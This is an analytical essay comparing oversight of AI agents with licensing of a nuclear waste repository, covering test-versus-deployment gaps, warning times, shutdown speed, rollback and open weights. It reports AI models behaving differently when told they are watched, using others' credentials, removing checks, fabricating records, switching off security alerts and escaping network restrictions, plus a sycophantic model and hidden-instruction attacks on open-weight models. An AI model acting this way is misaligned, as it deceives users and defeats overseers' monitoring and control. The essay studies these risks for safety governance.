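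A developer can treat this as a calibration problem by measuring the same behavior in tests and in real use and adjusting for the gap. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has started to track the gap. In this respect a developer is better off than DOE, which could compare laboratory samples with samples from a heated test drift but not from a closed repository.

The adjustment works only for behavior common enough to count in real use, and it may not carry over to the next model. In the OpenAI study, applying the correction from the model with the smallest gap to the model with the largest would have produced an error of 27 points. More realistic tests help for a while, but according to Infobae, OpenAI expects a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models to look artificial to the next.

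A model that distinguished between monitored and unmonitored use would be even harder to handle, because the developer would have no representative sample to compare with. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes a study in which ten models followed a rule more often, by about 5 to 50 points on average, when told that someone might be monitoring their answers. The models were choosing between options in written dilemmas, so the result only suggests how agents might behave at work.

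### Whether the warning comes before the harm

A program gives useful warning only if:

time from first sign to harm > time to notice + time to decide + time to reverse

The table gives rough orders of magnitude. The repository figures are estimates from DOE's design, and the AI figures draw on OpenAI's published alert and shutdown times.

| | Repository before closure | AI agent on the developer's servers |
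|---|---|---|
| First sign to harm | Probably thousands of years | Minutes to months |
| Time to notice | Days to decades | Seconds to months |
| Time to decide | Months to years | Up to 30 minutes for an urgent alert |
| Time to reverse | Probably decades | 35 seconds to stop the model; longer to repair its effects |

The repository easily passes this test for any error that shows up before closure. A camera might record an unexpected drip in the tenth year, long before water could corrode a package. But some errors, such as a mistake about how water returns after the hot stage, cannot show up before closure.

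AI systems give many more early signs. According to Infobae, OpenAI's automated auditors found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records without telling the user. Each case could prompt a correction before the same behavior did serious damage. In another case, an agent misread a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as applying to security alerts and switched them off, removing a source of warning as well as a safeguard.

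Sudden failure is the most serious difficulty for this premise, because there may be no small violations first, or no time to respond to them. In the incident that led OpenAI to pause its long-running model, the model took about an hour to find a way around its network restrictions. Under OpenAI's later rule that staff clear alerts within 30 minutes, and with its reported 35-second shutdown, staff would have stopped the model in time if an alert had come in the first 29 minutes, but not if it had come when the model published its results. A new model can also gain an ability abruptly. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thinks the latest Claude's gains in biology are modest, but he doubts that Anthropic's method of comparing each model with the last will give advance notice of a real jump. The best answer to such cases is to restrict what the system can reach, which is more like a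 barrier than a monitoring program. A model without network access cannot break into another company's computers, however quickly it works.

### Someone able and willing to act

The NRC could refuse to let DOE seal the repository, and it would have decades to decide. But DOE had strong reasons to continue, and no measurement is known to have stopped the project.

An AI company can stop a model in seconds, without a hearing or a license amendment, and OpenAI has paused access and canceled a release on its own initiative. But the company loses money by stopping a model, and it usually decides what counts as a reason to stop. Mowshowitz asks what result in Anthropic's biology tests would have crossed the company's next threshold, since the scores keep rising without crossing it. He also disputes Anthropic's judgment that its new model had not crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research.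 A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up such research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, but that estimate was for a closely related internal model, so it does not settle the question.

Outsiders can now examine an AI company's work but cannot stop it. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a plan for Transluce staff to spend six weeks inside OpenAI reviewing its alignment evaluations. Six weeks may be enough to judge whether the tests are good, but it covers only part of one model's life.

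Some authors want a regulator to approve frontier models before release. *Certified Safe* (2024) favors such approval but notes that a firm could still deploy a different model from the one approved. NRC inspectors would be unlikely to miss a change of waste package, but an AI regulator would need technical means to confirm which model was running. Routine updates could cause a mismatch even when nobody intended to deceive.

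### What a developer can undo

Retrieval would take DOE many years, but it could undo the disposal almost completely, because intact packages leave little behind in the rock. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch back to the previous version almost at once. This speed is the clearest advantage AI has over a repository, and it makes cautious release much easier, because a company can try a change on 1 percent of users, watch the results and withdraw it the same day.

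Returning to an earlier version of an AI model is only as safe as that version. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a forum post written in an afternoon, attributes delusions and suicides among users after the withdrawal to the restored model. The post is weak evidence of cause, but the concern is real because the earlier version may share the fault in a milder form, and its record may have been too short to reveal it. Removing the model also cannot recover a leaked file or reverse a decision that a user made on its advice.

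Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, removes this premise. Anyone can copy them, so the developer cannot recall the model or learn how people are using it. Hatz notes that even authors who want to govern computer chips somewhat like uranium concede that weight release has no direct nuclear parallel. The nearest equivalent in Part 63 is permanent closure, which suggests confirming a model's performance before releasing its weights. A developer could run the model on its own servers for several months and release the weights only if the results matched its predictions. Those results would not fully apply after release, because users can retrain the model or remove its safeguards. In Gray Swan's independent tests, models with open weights were generally more vulnerable to hidden malicious instructions than closed ones, and attacks compromised one Nvidia model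 94.3 percent of the time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. Outside researchers can examine the internal signals of an open model, which Li and colleagues could not do with closed models. This may help them find a fault the developer missed, but they could not withdraw the copies already made.
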